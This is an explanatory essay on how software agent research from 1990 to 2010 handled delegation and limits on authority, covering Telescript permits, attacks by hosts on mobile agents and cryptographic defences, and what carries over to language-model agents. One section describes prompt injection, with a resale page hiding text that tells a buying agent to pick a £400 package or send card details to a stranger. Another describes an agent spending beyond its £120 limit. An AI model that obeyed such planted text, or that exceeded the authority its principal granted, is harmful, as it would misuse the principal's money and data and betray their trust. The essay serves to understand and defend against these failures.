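# Delegation and authority in software agent research before language models: what was solved, what failed and what carries over

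## What software agents were, and the claim that their lessons were forgotten

A software agent is a program that carries out a task on someone's behalf with some discretion over how or when. Between about 1990 and 2010, researchers in universities and company laboratories built many of them, including programs that kept calendars, sorted mail, compared prices or bargained with one another. Some could move from computer to computer while running. The word "agent" became popular in the computing press around 1994, along with the World Wide Web, which gave people more information than they could go through by hand. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, searched Google Scholar for the phrase "software agents" and got 463 results for 1990–1994, 6,320 for 1995–1999 and 16,700 for 2005–2009. They admit that such counts are rough, but the rise is large. In the 2020s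 people began using the word again for programs built around large language models, and some veterans of the earlier field complained that the new builders had not read their work.

### What made a program an agent

Researchers never settled on one definition of an agent. The best known came from Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings in 1995. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (Botti, 2025) summarises it as four properties: autonomy (working without constant direction), reactivity (responding to changes in its surroundings), proactivity (taking steps towards a goal unprompted) and social capability (dealing with other programs or people).

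Suppose someone wants two tickets for a concert on Friday and will pay up to £120 for the pair. With an ordinary program, such as a ticket shop's order form, the buyer finds the shop, picks the seats and presses the button, and the program only processes the order. An agent takes the request and decides how to carry it out. It picks a shop, tries another when that one sells out, checks again at nine the next morning because more seats go on sale then, and exchanges messages with the seller's software. This agent has all four properties, though it need not be very intelligent. The border between agents and ordinary programs is blurry, and Botti counts even a thermostat as a simple agent. For delegation, the important feature is the agent's discretion to make choices that the buyer has left open.

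The buyer here is the principal, the person or organisation for whom an agent acts. Delegation means handing the agent a task, with or without the permissions needed to do it. An agent needs a card number to buy tickets, but not to find them and report back. The vocabulary comes from the law and is older than computers. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a study of whether language-model agents keep to what their users allowed, quotes the American Law Institute's definition, in which an agent acts "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control".

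Authority is what the agent may do in the principal's name, as distinct from what it is able to do. An agent that holds the buyer's card number is able to spend up to the card's limit, perhaps £3,000, even if its authority is only £120. The limits on an authority make up its scope: which actions, on what, up to what amount and until when. For the tickets, the scope is one purchase of two seats at one concert, for up to £120, before Friday evening. If the agent pays £130 for better seats, it has gone outside its scope even if the buyer is delighted. *Act on Your Behalf* treats this as a failure in its own right, because trust and the sense of control suffer even when nobody is harmed. Some buyers would not mind the extra £10, but a buyer who cannot rely on the limit has a good reason not to share the card number.

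### Authority, intent and trust

The ticket agent's £120 spending limit can be enforced in several ways, some stronger than others. The buyer can state the limit in the instruction and rely on the agent to follow it. The programmer can build a check into the agent's code. The bank can issue a card that refuses any payment above £120, which works even if the agent is faulty or someone else has taken control of it. When the agent passes part of the job to another agent, it becomes harder to say what limits the authority. *DelegateGuard* (2026), a design for controlling such hand-overs, attributes the problem to subtasks that inherit more authority than they need and keep it for too long. It allows permissions to be narrowed, but never widened, as they pass from one agent to the next.

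An agent that stays strictly within its stated limits can still buy the wrong tickets. It might pay £110 for two seats at opposite ends of the hall because its principal thought sitting together was too obvious to mention. To find out what principals wanted, researchers tried forms, hand-written rules, formulas that score each outcome, programs that watched their users and guessed, and programs that interrupted to ask. Every method requires some effort from the principal or leads to some mistakes, and an agent that needs answers to forty questions before it buys two tickets doesn't save any time.

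The buyer has little basis for trusting the agent, because they see only two tickets and a receipt, not the shops it skipped or any commission its maker collects from the shop it chose. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that human delegates bear responsibility by default and that institutions for reviewing their work developed at a human pace, whereas programs come with neither. Early research mostly neglected accountability. In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) checked six definitions of an agent from the 1990s for any element of it, such as an obligation towards others, and found one only in Cristiano Castelfranchi's 1994 definition. The sample is small and hand-picked, and definitions may not show how actual systems worked. Trust does matter to users, though. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) cites earlier work in which it was the factor most strongly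 tied to people's willingness to hand tasks to AI.

### Four lines of research

An ambitious idea of the early 1990s was the mobile agent, a running program that moves itself and its data from one computer to another. Networks were slow and connection time cost money. Instead of exchanging dozens of messages with a ticket seller across the Atlantic, the ticket agent would move to the seller's machine, search there and return with the tickets, perhaps while its principal's computer was switched off. Telescript, the system that made the idea famous, gave each mobile agent permits that limited what it could do. Its makers and their imitators hoped for a network full of these agents, and by the late 1990s there were many experimental systems.

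Work on BDI agents (for belief, desire and intention) began with a theory of human planning that the philosopher Michael Bratman published in 1987, and it flourished in the 1990s. A BDI program keeps explicit records of what it takes to be true (its beliefs), the goals it could pursue (its desires) and the goals it has committed to (its intentions). On each pass through its loop, it updates its beliefs, works out which goals are now open, commits to some of them and acts. Because of this commitment, a ticket agent that has settled on two balcony seats does not replan every time the price changes. It drops the intention only when it has the seats, when the seats are gone or when something more important comes up. Researchers hoped for programs that would keep to their plans but still change them when necessary, and whose reasons a person could read directly from the data. Castelfranchi and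 Rino Falcone used the same vocabulary to work out exactly what one party delegates to another.

Shopping agents arrived with the first web shops, around 1995. They visited a list of shops, extracted the price from each page and showed the buyer a comparison. More ambitious plans had them do the buying too. People hoped that searching would take buyers almost no effort and that sellers would have to compete. But shops designed their pages for people, so programmers had to write or train a small extraction program for each site, and it broke when the shop changed its layout. In 2001 Tim Berners-Lee and two colleagues proposed a more general solution, the Semantic Web, in which web pages would carry labels that programs could interpret. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, 2025) argues that it stalled mainly because labelling was expensive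 and nobody found a business model to pay for it.

In automated negotiation, an agent represented each side of a deal. Researchers borrowed two tools from game theory. A protocol fixes who may make which offer and when, and each agent's utility function is a formula that scores every possible outcome by how much the principal wants it. With this formula, the ticket agent can work out that row five at £58 a seat is preferable to row twenty at £45, and bargain accordingly. Kasbah, an experimental marketplace of 1996, let people set how their agents would haggle. Research continued through the 2000s, with the aim of reaching agreements that suited both sides better than those people have the patience to reach by hand. Botti recounts that by the end of that decade, a European research programme was studying negotiation, trust and reputation together under the name of agreement technologies.

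Agents from different makers also needed a common language. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body founded in 1996, published one in which every message was labelled with its purpose, such as informing or requesting. FIPA also formally defined when an agent could properly send each type of message. Much of the later dispute is about this language.

### How the field judged itself in 1999

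In 1996 Hyacinth Nwana, a researcher at British Telecommunications, warned that an information business that did not invest in agents might be committing "commercial hara-kiri". Pitkäranta and Hyvönen compare this warning with a 1999 review, *A Perspective on Software Agents Research*, in which Nwana and Ndumu doubted that the field had made much progress since 1994.

Nwana and Ndumu's test case is close to the concert tickets. A personal agent arranges a trip from a town outside London to the East Coast of the USA by dealing with the software of airlines, hotels and car-hire firms. They listed what the agent would have to do and assessed how far research had got. The agent must find out which services exist, exchange messages with them, and agree with them on what words mean, so that "first leg" means part of a journey to both programs. It must also get data from old booking databases not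 designed for outside access, fit the parts of the trip together, and afterwards watch for strikes and bad weather. They thought the challenges had been adequately met only in planning and coordination, and much of that work was older than 1994. They considered agreement on the meaning of words perhaps the main obstacle, but remarkably few papers had addressed it.

Nwana and Ndumu were also critical of agents for individual users. Pattie Maes of MIT had proposed in 1994 that an agent would watch its user work, learn, and suggest better ways of working. Five years later, Nwana and Ndumu found that this had not been proved even in demonstrations. Researchers had quietly replaced it with a weaker claim, in which the agent starts from a profile of the user and recommends films or CDs. Virtually no system could handle a request like a report on six competitors' results for no more than £400 in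 access fees. Danny Lange, a champion of mobile agents, had offered seven good reasons for them in 1998, including lighter network traffic and robustness against faults. But hundreds of experimental systems had produced no clear application that needed mobility.

They saw "much re-invention of wheels" instead of progress, and they told their colleagues to go back to the literature of the late 1970s and 1980s. The charge that agent builders ignore their predecessors is therefore more than 25 years old.

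The review is openly opinionated and rests on its authors' experience of building agents more than on any systematic count. Even so, it is revealing that none of the six obstacles in the travel example concerns permission. The review mentions trust, privacy and security only briefly, as problems that arise once an agent carries a personal profile or runs on someone else's machine. It also doesn't say what would enforce the £400 cap in the example.

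### Language-model agents and prompt injection

A language-model agent is a software agent whose decisions come from a large language model that can call tools. The model is trained on vast amounts of text and can itself only produce text. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a paper on the security of such systems, describes a loop in which the model reads its context, meaning all the text it is currently given, and proposes an action in a fixed format, such as a payment with an amount and a payee. Other software carries out the action and adds the result to the context. The model then reads the updated context and continues, without anyone having set the order of steps in advance.

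For the ticket buyer, this removes many of the problems that defeated the agents of 1999. The model can read a page written for people and follow an instruction like "two together, not behind a pillar". But the user now grants authority in the same loose English. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) says an agent should infer helpful steps without inventing new authority. The line between the two is hard to draw when, for example, the agent meets a £6 booking fee on top of the £120, or could join the venue's membership scheme to get into the early sale. The survey recommends access that is narrow, temporary and revocable, and confirmation requests that state the actual effect, such as the sum and the seller, instead of a bare "continue?".

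The same way of reading creates a weakness that older shopping agents hardly had. Prompt injection is text placed in material that a language-model agent reads, which the agent then follows as if its principal had written it. The buyer's request and the ticket shop's page both reach the model as text, and nothing reliably makes it treat the first as an instruction and the second as information. A resale site could hide a line in its page telling any purchasing agent to choose the £400 package, or to send the card details to a stranger, and the agent might comply. A shopping agent of 1995 took a number from the page, so a false price could mislead it, but no sentence on the page could give it a new task. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) lists prompt injection among the drawbacks of replacing formal interfaces with free text.

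### The "reinventing the wheel" dispute

By early 2025, veterans of agent research were publicly complaining that their work had been forgotten. In a January blog post, *Agents have come a long way…*, the agent researcher Giuseppe Vizzari described current development as "no past" and wrote that even academics neglect more than thirty years of work on agents. He also conceded that this work never had the impact of other branches of AI. In March, Pitkäranta and Hyvönen called software agents and the Semantic Web a forgotten wave of AI. They had gone through sixteen illustrated histories of AI, and none showed either topic as a boom. This is decent evidence of neglect by people who draw timelines, but weaker evidence about people who build agents.

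Botti made the fullest case, in June 2025, by comparing the new systems with the old concepts. A language model that splits up a job and hands the pieces to helper agents is doing hierarchical task planning. A model that chooses between a search engine and a calculator is selecting from a set of actions, as agents always did. IBM's example of "agentic AI", a house whose thermostat, lights and appliances each have an agent, is a familiar kind of multi-agent system. He concludes that these concepts already exist and that builders should adopt the earlier work on communication standards, negotiation, trust and limits on autonomy. He grants that language models have a new ability to break down an arbitrary instruction, where a hard-coded BDI agent had only a fixed library of plans. The comparison of concepts is persuasive, but it includes no case in which an old technique demonstrably improved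 a new agent.

*Fetch.ai* (2025) makes a similar criticism about coordination, saying that current frameworks suffer from misunderstandings that standard message languages had already dealt with. The paper comes from a company that builds agent infrastructure and so has a commercial interest in the answer.

One reply is that the old agents were too narrow to teach much. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes them as relying on predefined rules and formal logic in closed environments, and presents language-model agents as a third paradigm, after symbolic agents and agents trained by trial and error. Petrova and colleagues compare three generations of agents by how they establish meaning, exchange messages, reason and find each other. They think the individual agents were the main bottleneck, because the agents could not reason well enough to make the standards worth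 using.

The argument that the standards were too heavy comes from the same comparison. FIPA's conversations were complex and depended on a record of earlier messages, while the web used simple requests that could each be handled alone. In trials, even agents that complied with the standard needed extra agreements before they could work together. Petrova and colleagues read today's lighter protocols, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol for connecting agents to tools, as a response to those failures. If they are right, later designers did learn from the old standards, though mostly what to avoid.

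Bădică and colleagues answer Botti directly. They share his view that "agentic" is a buzzword for an established field, and they compare classic agents with language-model agents on architecture, tools, messages, coordination, negotiation and norms. Where a classic negotiator had a utility function, a language-model negotiator may have a sentence in its instructions saying that it values long-term relationships. The result is more flexible and much harder to predict, and they describe it as "building a new kind of wheel". They also point to hybrids such as ChatBDI, which keeps the BDI structure and puts a language model inside it, so at least some of the older work is still used. They report a harsher view from Emanuele La Malfa and colleagues, who argue that many systems sold as multi-agent barely qualify because the models inside them learned to answer users and not to deal with other agents.

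*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) takes a middle position in practice. It keeps the classical picture of agents with private memories and a communication channel between them, but measures how an agent behaves when it runs instead of trying to prove what it is committed to.

Nearly all of this argument concerns how agents communicate and reason, and the evidence of failure comes from message languages, shared vocabularies and plan libraries. It bears less directly on delegation. A bank card with a £120 limit works the same way whether hand-written rules or a language model chose the seats, so an old way of limiting authority might carry over almost unchanged. A questionnaire about seating preferences may be largely unnecessary once a program can understand a sentence. Prompt injection could undermine methods that worked well enough when an agent took orders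 only from its principal.

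## Telescript: permits that travelled with the agent

Telescript was a programming language for mobile agents, together with the software that ran it. General Magic, a Californian company founded in 1990, developed it, and in September 1994 AT&T opened a public service that used it. *D'Agents* (Gray, Kotz and colleagues, 1998), which describes a later system from Dartmouth College, calls Telescript the first commercial mobile-agent system. Telescript's designers had to address authority from the start because an agent ran unattended on someone else's computer, and both the agent's principal and the computer's owner needed some assurance about what it could do there.

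### Places, agents and the "go" instruction

James White helped lead the team that designed Telescript. In *Mobile Agent White Paper*, White (1996) uses the example of deleting *n* old files from a distant server to show how many messages a mobile agent saves. Without an agent, the user's computer requests a list of the files and then each deletion. With the replies, that makes 2(*n* + 1) messages, or 102 for fifty files. A mobile agent makes one trip to the server and sorts and deletes the files there.

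Telescript treats the network as a collection of places. Each place offers a service, usually through an agent that stays there permanently, such as one that sells theatre tickets. Another agent can travel to a place with the "go" instruction, which takes the destination and conditions such as a deadline. The engine, the program that runs Telescript on each computer, packs up the agent's code and current data and sends them. If the trip succeeds, the agent's next instruction runs at the destination. If it fails, the agent receives an error that its programmer can plan for. After the agent arrives, a "meet" instruction puts it in contact with the resident agent, so each can call the other's procedures.

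Every agent and every place also carried the identity of its principal, which White calls its "authority". An agent could not hide or forge this identity. Places on computers with the same operator formed a region. Before an agent could enter another region, the region it was leaving had to prove whom the agent represented, cryptographically if the destination insisted. A shop could therefore bill the right person or decline to serve them. White also expected the lack of anonymity to discourage viruses.

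White's sample program uses the identity for ordinary access control, applied to agents that may have only just arrived. A warehouse place gives its catalogue to any agent that requests it, but first compares the agent's principal with its own. The warehouse's own agents receive a catalogue they can edit, while a customer's agent receives a read-only one and gets an error if it tries to change a price.

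### How permits combined

Knowing whom an agent represents does not limit how much it does. *System and method for distributed computation*, the Telescript patent by White, Helgeson and Steedman, criticises an earlier design for self-moving programs because it provided no security, so a malicious program could interfere with its neighbours. Telescript addressed this by attaching a piece of data called a permit to each agent.

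A permit could grant the right to use a particular instruction, such as the one that creates other agents. It could also grant an amount of a resource: a lifetime in seconds, a size in bytes, or a quantity of computation, which White calls the agent's allowance. An agent could read its permit but not enlarge it.

An agent's principal, the operator of the region and the owner of the place could each set a permit for the agent. It could do only what all three allowed, so for any amount the smallest figure applied. A faulty agent could harm all of them by running up its principal's bill or tying up the machine it was visiting. When the agent moved on, the next place's restrictions replaced those of the old one. Its effective permit could change at every stop, but it never went beyond what the principal had granted.

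Telescript's response depended on the kind of limit an agent reached. If an agent tried an instruction it had no right to use, Telescript blocked the attempt. If it exceeded an amount, Telescript destroyed the agent. An agent could also set itself a tighter, temporary limit. If it exceeded that limit, it only received a notice and could change course, which White suggests as a way for an agent to recover from its own programming mistakes. The difference matters to the principal because a destroyed agent does not return, and anything it has found out is lost.

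Suppose the principal allows an agent 1,000 units of computation, the region allows 600 and the place allows 400, so the agent has 400. It limits itself to 360 units, 90% of its allowance, and keeps the other 40 for the journey home. It then creates a helper to search part of the catalogue and gives it 150, which leaves 210 for its own work. If the agent overruns its own limit, it gets a notice and can still use the reserve to return. If the helper overruns its 150, Telescript destroys the helper, and the first agent can finish its search.

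The 10% reserve comes from White's sample shopping agent, but that agent calculates its 90% warning level before it leaves home, from the permit that applies there. With the figures above and no tighter limit at home, it would set the level at 900 units, and the place would destroy the agent at 400. To be safe, the agent would have to reread its permit on arrival and recalculate the level. It could do this easily enough, since an agent had to accept a place's restrictions to enter.

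A Telescript agent that created others could give them only rights it had, and had to share its allowance with them. Ashley McClenaghan of APM, a company in Cambridge, considered secure permits crucial for stopping agents from copying themselves until the computer crashed, according to a summary passed on in *Info on Telescript* (Johnson, 1994). If every agent could create two more with a full allowance of 1,000 units each, the tenth generation alone would have 1,024 agents and more than a million units to spend. With a shared allowance, the whole family gets 1,000 units however large it grows. Telescript's limits are an early example of attenuation, the rule in *DelegateGuard* that permissions can only narrow from one agent to the next. Later systems expressed the rule in chains of signed certificates.

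### The assumption of honest machines

Some limits, such as the number of times an agent could move, applied across several computers. Gray and colleagues explain that Telescript kept these as plain counters that went down as the agent travelled. That was enough only because Telescript assumed every machine was trustworthy. A dishonest host could have reset a counter, and attacks by hosts on visiting agents became a separate research problem.

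The assumption was reasonable on a network that AT&T ran itself, but much less so on the Internet. In *Mobile agent security and Telescript*, Tardo and Valente (1996) of General Magic called the security features sufficient for a first generation of applications, "subject to certain operating restrictions". They described the safe hosting of arbitrary, previously unseen programs as the ultimate goal.

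Most later systems protected their machines much as Telescript had. They verified the agent's owner, set the agent's limits accordingly and ran it in an environment that could enforce those limits. Limiting an agent's total consumption across machines with different operators was harder. Gray and colleagues planned to do this with electronic cash, as did several other projects, but in 1998 they knew of little work on building it.

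### What a permit could not express

White's shopping agent takes a product name and a target price from its principal. It travels to the warehouse and, if the price is above the target, waits for it to fall. When the price reaches the target, the agent returns home and reports it. The agent does not buy anything, so the principal still makes the final decision.

The warehouse cuts all its prices by 5% on the first of each month, without telling customers in advance. Suppose the product costs $100 and the target is $90. The price falls to $95, then $90.25, then $85.74, and the agent returns after the third cut. Many people would rather have heard about the $90.25 price a month earlier, but the program has no way to record that the target was approximate. The outcome is worse if the agent reaches its own time limit just before the third cut. It then goes home and, when its principal asks for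 the report, returns an error instead of a price, although the $90.25 figure is still in its data.

The agent carried the target price as a number separate from its permit, and only the agent's own code compared that number with the catalogue. The engine enforced the permit's limits on computing from outside the agent, but it did not enforce the limit on price. If the programmer had written the comparison the wrong way round, the engine would not have caught the mistake, because the agent would have stayed within its lifetime and its allowance.

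Other agents in White's paper do spend money. One serves a woman called Mary, who wants to spend Friday evenings with her boyfriend, Paul. Every Friday it randomly picks a recent romantic comedy that it has not picked before, orders a medium pepperoni pizza, and charges both to Mary's Visa card. The sellers' agents check that the name on the card matches the agent's principal, which should stop a stranger's agent from using it. But the check would also pass if Mary were away that week or Paul had stopped eating meat, so the agent could buy something she did not want while staying within its permit. A tighter permit would not help, since an unwanted pizza takes no more computation to order than any other.

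White's design leaves such matters to the application's programmer. That is sensible for a programming language, but it means Telescript was much better at limiting what an agent could consume than at conveying what the principal wanted.

### Why the product disappeared

AT&T's PersonaLink served the owners of two handheld devices, Sony's Magic Link and Motorola's Envoy, and its agents carried out customised messaging tasks. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T May Unplug PersonaLink Network* (1996), it was the only commercial online service using Telescript and had failed to attract much business. In July of that year, AT&T (1996) announced that PersonaLink would close on 30 August as part of a move from proprietary networks to the Internet. General Magic had also licensed Telescript to telephone companies in Europe and Japan, including for a Japanese trial meant to support 5,000 users.

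General Magic had already begun to change direction. Until the end of October 1995, only telephone companies had access to the instructions for programming Telescript agents. General Magic then put its development tools on the web for anyone to download. In Pen-Based Computing's *Speaking With General Magic's Jim White* (1995), White explained that five years earlier the company had seen no way to build a public network for its devices except through telephone companies. In June 1996 General Magic (1996) announced Tabriz, a package that added Telescript agents to ordinary web servers. The suggested price was $4,995, but customers could have a copy free for the first 90 days.

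Tabriz did not rescue the business. In its results for July to September, General Magic (1996) reported licensing revenue of $197,000, compared with about $2.7 million a year earlier. The company attributed the fall mainly to its shift towards Internet standards, and it cut its workforce from about 280 to about 200. By early 1998 Telescript had no role in its handheld software either, "not at all, zero", according to Steve Schramm, a vice president, in Pen-Based Computing's *The Reemergence of General Magic* (1998). He said the company hoped to reuse some of the agent technology in another product. Gray and colleagues reported the same year that General Magic had withdrawn Tabriz from the market.

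Much of Telescript's failure was commercial. General Magic tied its agents to devices and a network with few customers, and kept outside programmers away for the first year. Meanwhile, the web grew very quickly on open standards. Schramm still admired the founders' idea of a worldwide network on which anyone could set up a site, but said that network turned out to be the web instead of PersonaLink.

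There was also a technical cause. An agent could enter only a computer that ran a Telescript engine, so White was asking website owners to install one for agents that hardly existed yet, when anyone with a browser could already use their sites. Agents could also fetch pages from sites without an engine, but they then sent requests across the network, as a browser does, and lost the main benefit of travelling. This fits Nwana and Ndumu's 1999 complaint that nobody had found an application that clearly needed mobility.

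The permits disappeared because the product that used them was discontinued. Neither AT&T's closing announcement nor General Magic's results mention any failure of the permits, but this is only weak evidence that they worked. PersonaLink had one operator, few customers and a narrow range of tasks, so the permits probably never had to stop a determined attacker.

### Spending and step limits in Claude Code

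The need for an allowance returned with language-model agents, which can also run up a bill while nobody is watching. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, edits files, runs commands and can start subagents to do part of a job. Anthropic's *CLI reference*, the manual for the command-line version, describes two limits that a user can set on a run. Both work only in "print" mode, which is non-interactive and intended for scripts and other automated jobs.

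One option caps the dollars spent on API calls, the paid requests to the language model, including those made by subagents. Once spending reaches the cap, Claude Code won't start another subagent and stops any still running in the background, at least from version 2.1.217 onwards. A second option limits the number of turns, the rounds in which the model responds and acts. There is no turn limit by default, and a run that reaches one set by the user ends with an error. According to the manual, outside tool servers also have 30 seconds by default to connect at the start, but this doesn't limit the length of the run. A user who wants everything to end after an hour can have the operating system stop the program.

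Like Telescript's shared allowance, Claude Code's dollar cap prevents an agent from getting a bigger budget by creating helpers. In the worked example, a faulty helper could waste at most 150 units, but Claude Code's cap is a common pool, so one runaway subagent can use up the budget for all the others.

Claude Code also has a counterpart to the blocked instruction. For an unattended run, the user can have it deny any action that would need a person's approval. It can still take actions the user has approved in advance, and the dollar cap does not cover what those actions cost. If the user has given the agent free use of a shopping account, a $5 cap would not stop it from ordering a $400 ticket after spending 30 cents on the model.

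## Mobile agents on hostile computers

On the open Internet, nobody could assume that machines were honest, as Telescript had, so mobile-agent security had to address two problems. A host needed protection from visiting agents, which might be malicious or badly written, and an agent needed protection from its host. By about 2000, researchers had good working solutions to the first problem. They developed some clever cryptography for the second, known as the malicious host problem, but never found a general solution in software.

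### Protecting the host

D'Agents, the Dartmouth system, followed Telescript's approach. An agent could carry a digital signature, a number its owner computes with a private key and anyone can check with the matching public key. If the host recognised the owner, it ran the agent in a sandbox, an environment that checks each request for a file or a network connection against that owner's limits. An agent with an unknown owner counted as anonymous, and the host either refused it or gave it very little access. Gray and colleagues also treated an agent as anonymous once it had passed through an untrusted machine, because that machine might have altered it.

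Signatures alone would not have been enough. *On the Problem of Trust in Mobile Agent Systems* points out that a signature on code conveys trust only in the signer's identity. A careless programmer can still sign a dangerous program. The sandbox limits the harm even when the host has misjudged the signer. Sandboxes have bugs, but the host's owner can fix them because the host controls everything the agent does.

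### Why the agent was exposed

That same control makes the opposite problem hard. Suppose an agent is looking for a return flight from London to Lisbon for under £200. It visits the computers of three airlines, A, B and C, and carries a signing key so that it can commit its principal to a purchase. A offers £180, B £150 and C £195.

C's computer must be able to read the agent's memory to run the agent, so it can copy the key and sign an order for £2,000 in the principal's name. It can also raise the recorded fares of A and B to £250 so that C looks cheapest, or rewrite the agent's code to choose the highest fare. Encrypting the key doesn't help, because the agent has to decrypt it before signing and must carry whatever it needs to do that.

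Gray and colleagues describe an even easier attack, in which the airline keeps the agent on its own machine, pretends to be each competitor in turn and quotes higher fares in their names. The researchers expected many people to buy the same ready-made shopping agents, which sellers would soon learn to recognise and fool.

The obvious precaution is for agents to visit only trustworthy hosts. Gray and colleagues suggested the machines of large, well-known corporations, such as United Airlines. Concern for its reputation might well deter an airline from stealing keys, but it still has an interest in the result of a fare comparison.

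Another precaution is to keep the key on the principal's own computer. The 2003 survey *(How) Can Mobile Agents Do Secure Electronic Transactions on Untrusted Hosts?*, by Claessens, Preneel and Vandewalle, describes a design in which a master agent stays with its principal and sends a separate helper to each seller. The helpers return with signed offers and cannot buy anything. Since each helper visits only one seller, it carries no competitor's price for that seller to alter. The design is sensible, but the agent that visits the seller can no longer buy there, which was one reason for sending it.

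### Detecting tampering afterwards

Several defences were designed to detect a host's interference with an agent afterwards rather than prevent it. In 1996 William Farmer, Joshua Guttman and Vipin Swarup proposed state appraisal. The agent's programmer writes a function that examines the agent's data when the agent reaches a new host and works out which privileges it should have there. If C has changed the order from two seats to 100, the function finds an impossible value and the next host refuses to let the agent book. This works only if the next host is honest and the programmer foresaw the kind of tampering. The function would miss a fare changed from £150 to £250, because £250 is plausible.

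Execution traces, which Giovanni Vigna proposed in 1997, could catch subtler changes. Each host keeps a log of what the agent did there and signs a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if the log does. A principal who becomes suspicious can demand the full log, check it against the fingerprint and run the agent again. If C rewrote the comparison rule, the second run will produce a different result. But sending full logs takes a lot of bandwidth, and checking one means repeating the agent's work. The principal also needs a reason to be suspicious, and a host that only copies the signing key leaves no evidence of it in the log.

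Bennet Yee's partial result authentication codes protect the fares an agent has already collected. The agent leaves home with a secret key that only it and its principal know. At computer A, it uses this key to compute a short code from the £180 fare. It then derives a second key for B by putting the first through a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and deletes the first key. By the time it reaches C, it holds only the third key. C cannot produce a valid code for a false £250 fare from B, because that would require the second key. When the agent returns, the principal can recompute all the keys and check every code.

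The scheme depends on the earlier hosts behaving properly. If A secretly kept the first key, it can compute all the later ones and work with C to rewrite B's fare. The check also comes too late for an agent that buys at C, because C can show the agent false fares while it is deciding. In related schemes, each host signs its own offer together with a hash of the earlier ones, so anyone can check the chain. Claessens and colleagues note that Volker Roth found flaws in some of these protocols in 2001.

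### Hiding the secret for a few minutes

None of these methods keeps a key secret. In 1998 Fritz Hohl suggested that it might be enough to keep the key secret for a short time. In his "time-limited black box", a program scrambles the agent's code and data so that the host needs time to understand them. If that takes an hour and the agent's signing key expires after ten minutes, the key will have expired before the host can use it.

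It is hard to know whether scrambling an agent's code will keep a host from understanding it for, say, an hour. Claessens and colleagues found that little was known about how to measure the strength of such scrambling, whereas cryptographers can estimate how long it takes to factor a large number. A host can also run an agent without understanding it, feed it different fares and watch what it does.

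### Computing with encrypted functions

Sander and Tschudin challenged the common belief that an agent could not keep a secret without special hardware. They saw that a computer can sometimes carry out a calculation without being able to read it. Their method, published in 1998, worked for calculations expressed as polynomials.

Suppose the principal's secret function is 3*x*² + 5*x* + 2. The principal encrypts the numbers 3, 5 and 2 with a scheme that lets anyone add two encrypted numbers, or multiply one by an ordinary number, and get an encrypted result. A host whose own input is *x* = 4 multiplies the encrypted 3 by 16 and the encrypted 5 by 4, then adds both results to the encrypted 2. This gives an encrypted 70, which the host cannot read. The agent carries it back to the principal, who decrypts it.

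An airline could use such a function to score its own flight on price and journey time without learning how much the customer cares about either. But most programs are full of comparisons and branches, which the 1998 method could not handle. In 2009 Craig Gentry showed how to compute any function on encrypted data, but his method was very slow.

A harder limitation to overcome is that the result is encrypted, so the agent cannot act on it until it returns home. If the agent gives the host a readable answer such as "buy", the host can run the agent again with prices of £196, £197 and so on until the answer changes, and so discover the £200 limit. According to Claessens and colleagues, Joy Algesheimer and colleagues raised this objection in 2001 and proposed an independent online service that performs part of the calculation without learning what it is about. The principal then has to trust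 that service a little, and the agent needs a connection to it.

### The undetachable signature

A purchase requires a signature that the seller can read and check. An encrypted signing function that signed any order would give no protection, because C could have it sign an order for £2,000 without learning the key. Sander and Tschudin therefore proposed undetachable signatures, which join the signature to the function that writes the order, so that the host can obtain signatures only on orders of the permitted form.

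Their own version proved insecure. In 2000 Panayiotis Kotzanikolaou, Mike Burmester and Vassilis Chrissikopoulos built another version from RSA, a standard signature system. An RSA user has a public modulus *n*, a public exponent *e* and a private exponent *d*. The signature on a number *m* is *m*ᵈ mod *n*, the remainder after dividing *m*ᵈ by *n*. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power *e* modulo *n*, which gives *m* back.

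The principal writes down the conditions, such as one return flight to Lisbon for under £200, and hashes them together with their identity to get a number *h*. They compute *k* = *h*ᵈ mod *n* and give the agent *h* and *k*, but not *d*. The airline hashes its bid and the two parties' names to get a number *x*. It computes *m* = *h*ˣ mod *n* and *s* = *k*ˣ mod *n*. Since (*h*ᵈ)ˣ equals (*h*ˣ)ᵈ, *s* is a valid signature on *m*, although nobody used *d* on the airline's computer.

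With toy values of *n* = 33, *e* = 3, *d* = 7 and *h* = 2, the principal gets *k* = 29. A bid with *x* = 4 gives *m* = 16 and *s* = 25. Cubing 25 and taking the remainder after division by 33 gives 16, so the signature is correct.

A bank or a court can recompute *h* from the conditions and *x* from the bid, then check the signature and whether the bid meets the conditions. If C bids £2,000, the signature still passes, but the order is invalid because the bid breaks the signed conditions. If C changes the limit to £2,000, *h* changes too, and C cannot compute the new *k* without *d*.

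C can still sell the principal a £195 ticket when B had one for £150. It could perhaps also sell the principal fifty tickets, unless the conditions include an order number that can be used only once. The undetachable signature limits the damage a dishonest host can do, but doesn't make the host act in the principal's interest.

*A pragmatic alternative to undetachable signatures* (Borselius, Mitchell and Wilson, 2002) offers much the same protection with ordinary cryptography. The principal creates a new pair of keys for the agent and signs a certificate that contains the agent's public key, an early expiry date and the rules for its use. A seller checks the certificate and compares the order with the rules. A hostile host can steal the agent's private key, but any order outside the rules is invalid. The principal also has this key and could place an order, regret it and blame the host, so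 the paper suggests that the host add its own signature and the time to each order.

Telescript's permits limited how much computing an agent could do, but left any price limit to the agent's own code. Here the price limit is in a signed statement, which outsiders can check no matter what the host has done to the agent. This seems the defence against malicious hosts most worth reusing, and it needed no new mathematics.

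### What the 2001 impossibility result rules out

The ideal defence would have been a general obfuscator, a tool that rewrites any program so that it still works but reveals only what someone could learn by running it. An airline could then run the fare agent and see its answers but not the key it carries. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001), Boaz Barak and six colleagues proved that no such tool can exist.

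Their proof uses a pair of artificial programs. The first contains two long secret numbers. It returns the second number if its input is the first, and zero otherwise. The second program takes a program as input and returns 1 if that program, given the first secret number, returns the second. Someone who can only send inputs to the pair will almost certainly never guess the first secret number, so the first program looks as if it always returns zero. Someone who has the code, however scrambled, can feed the first program to the second and get a 1, so the code reveals something that the programs' answers alone would not.

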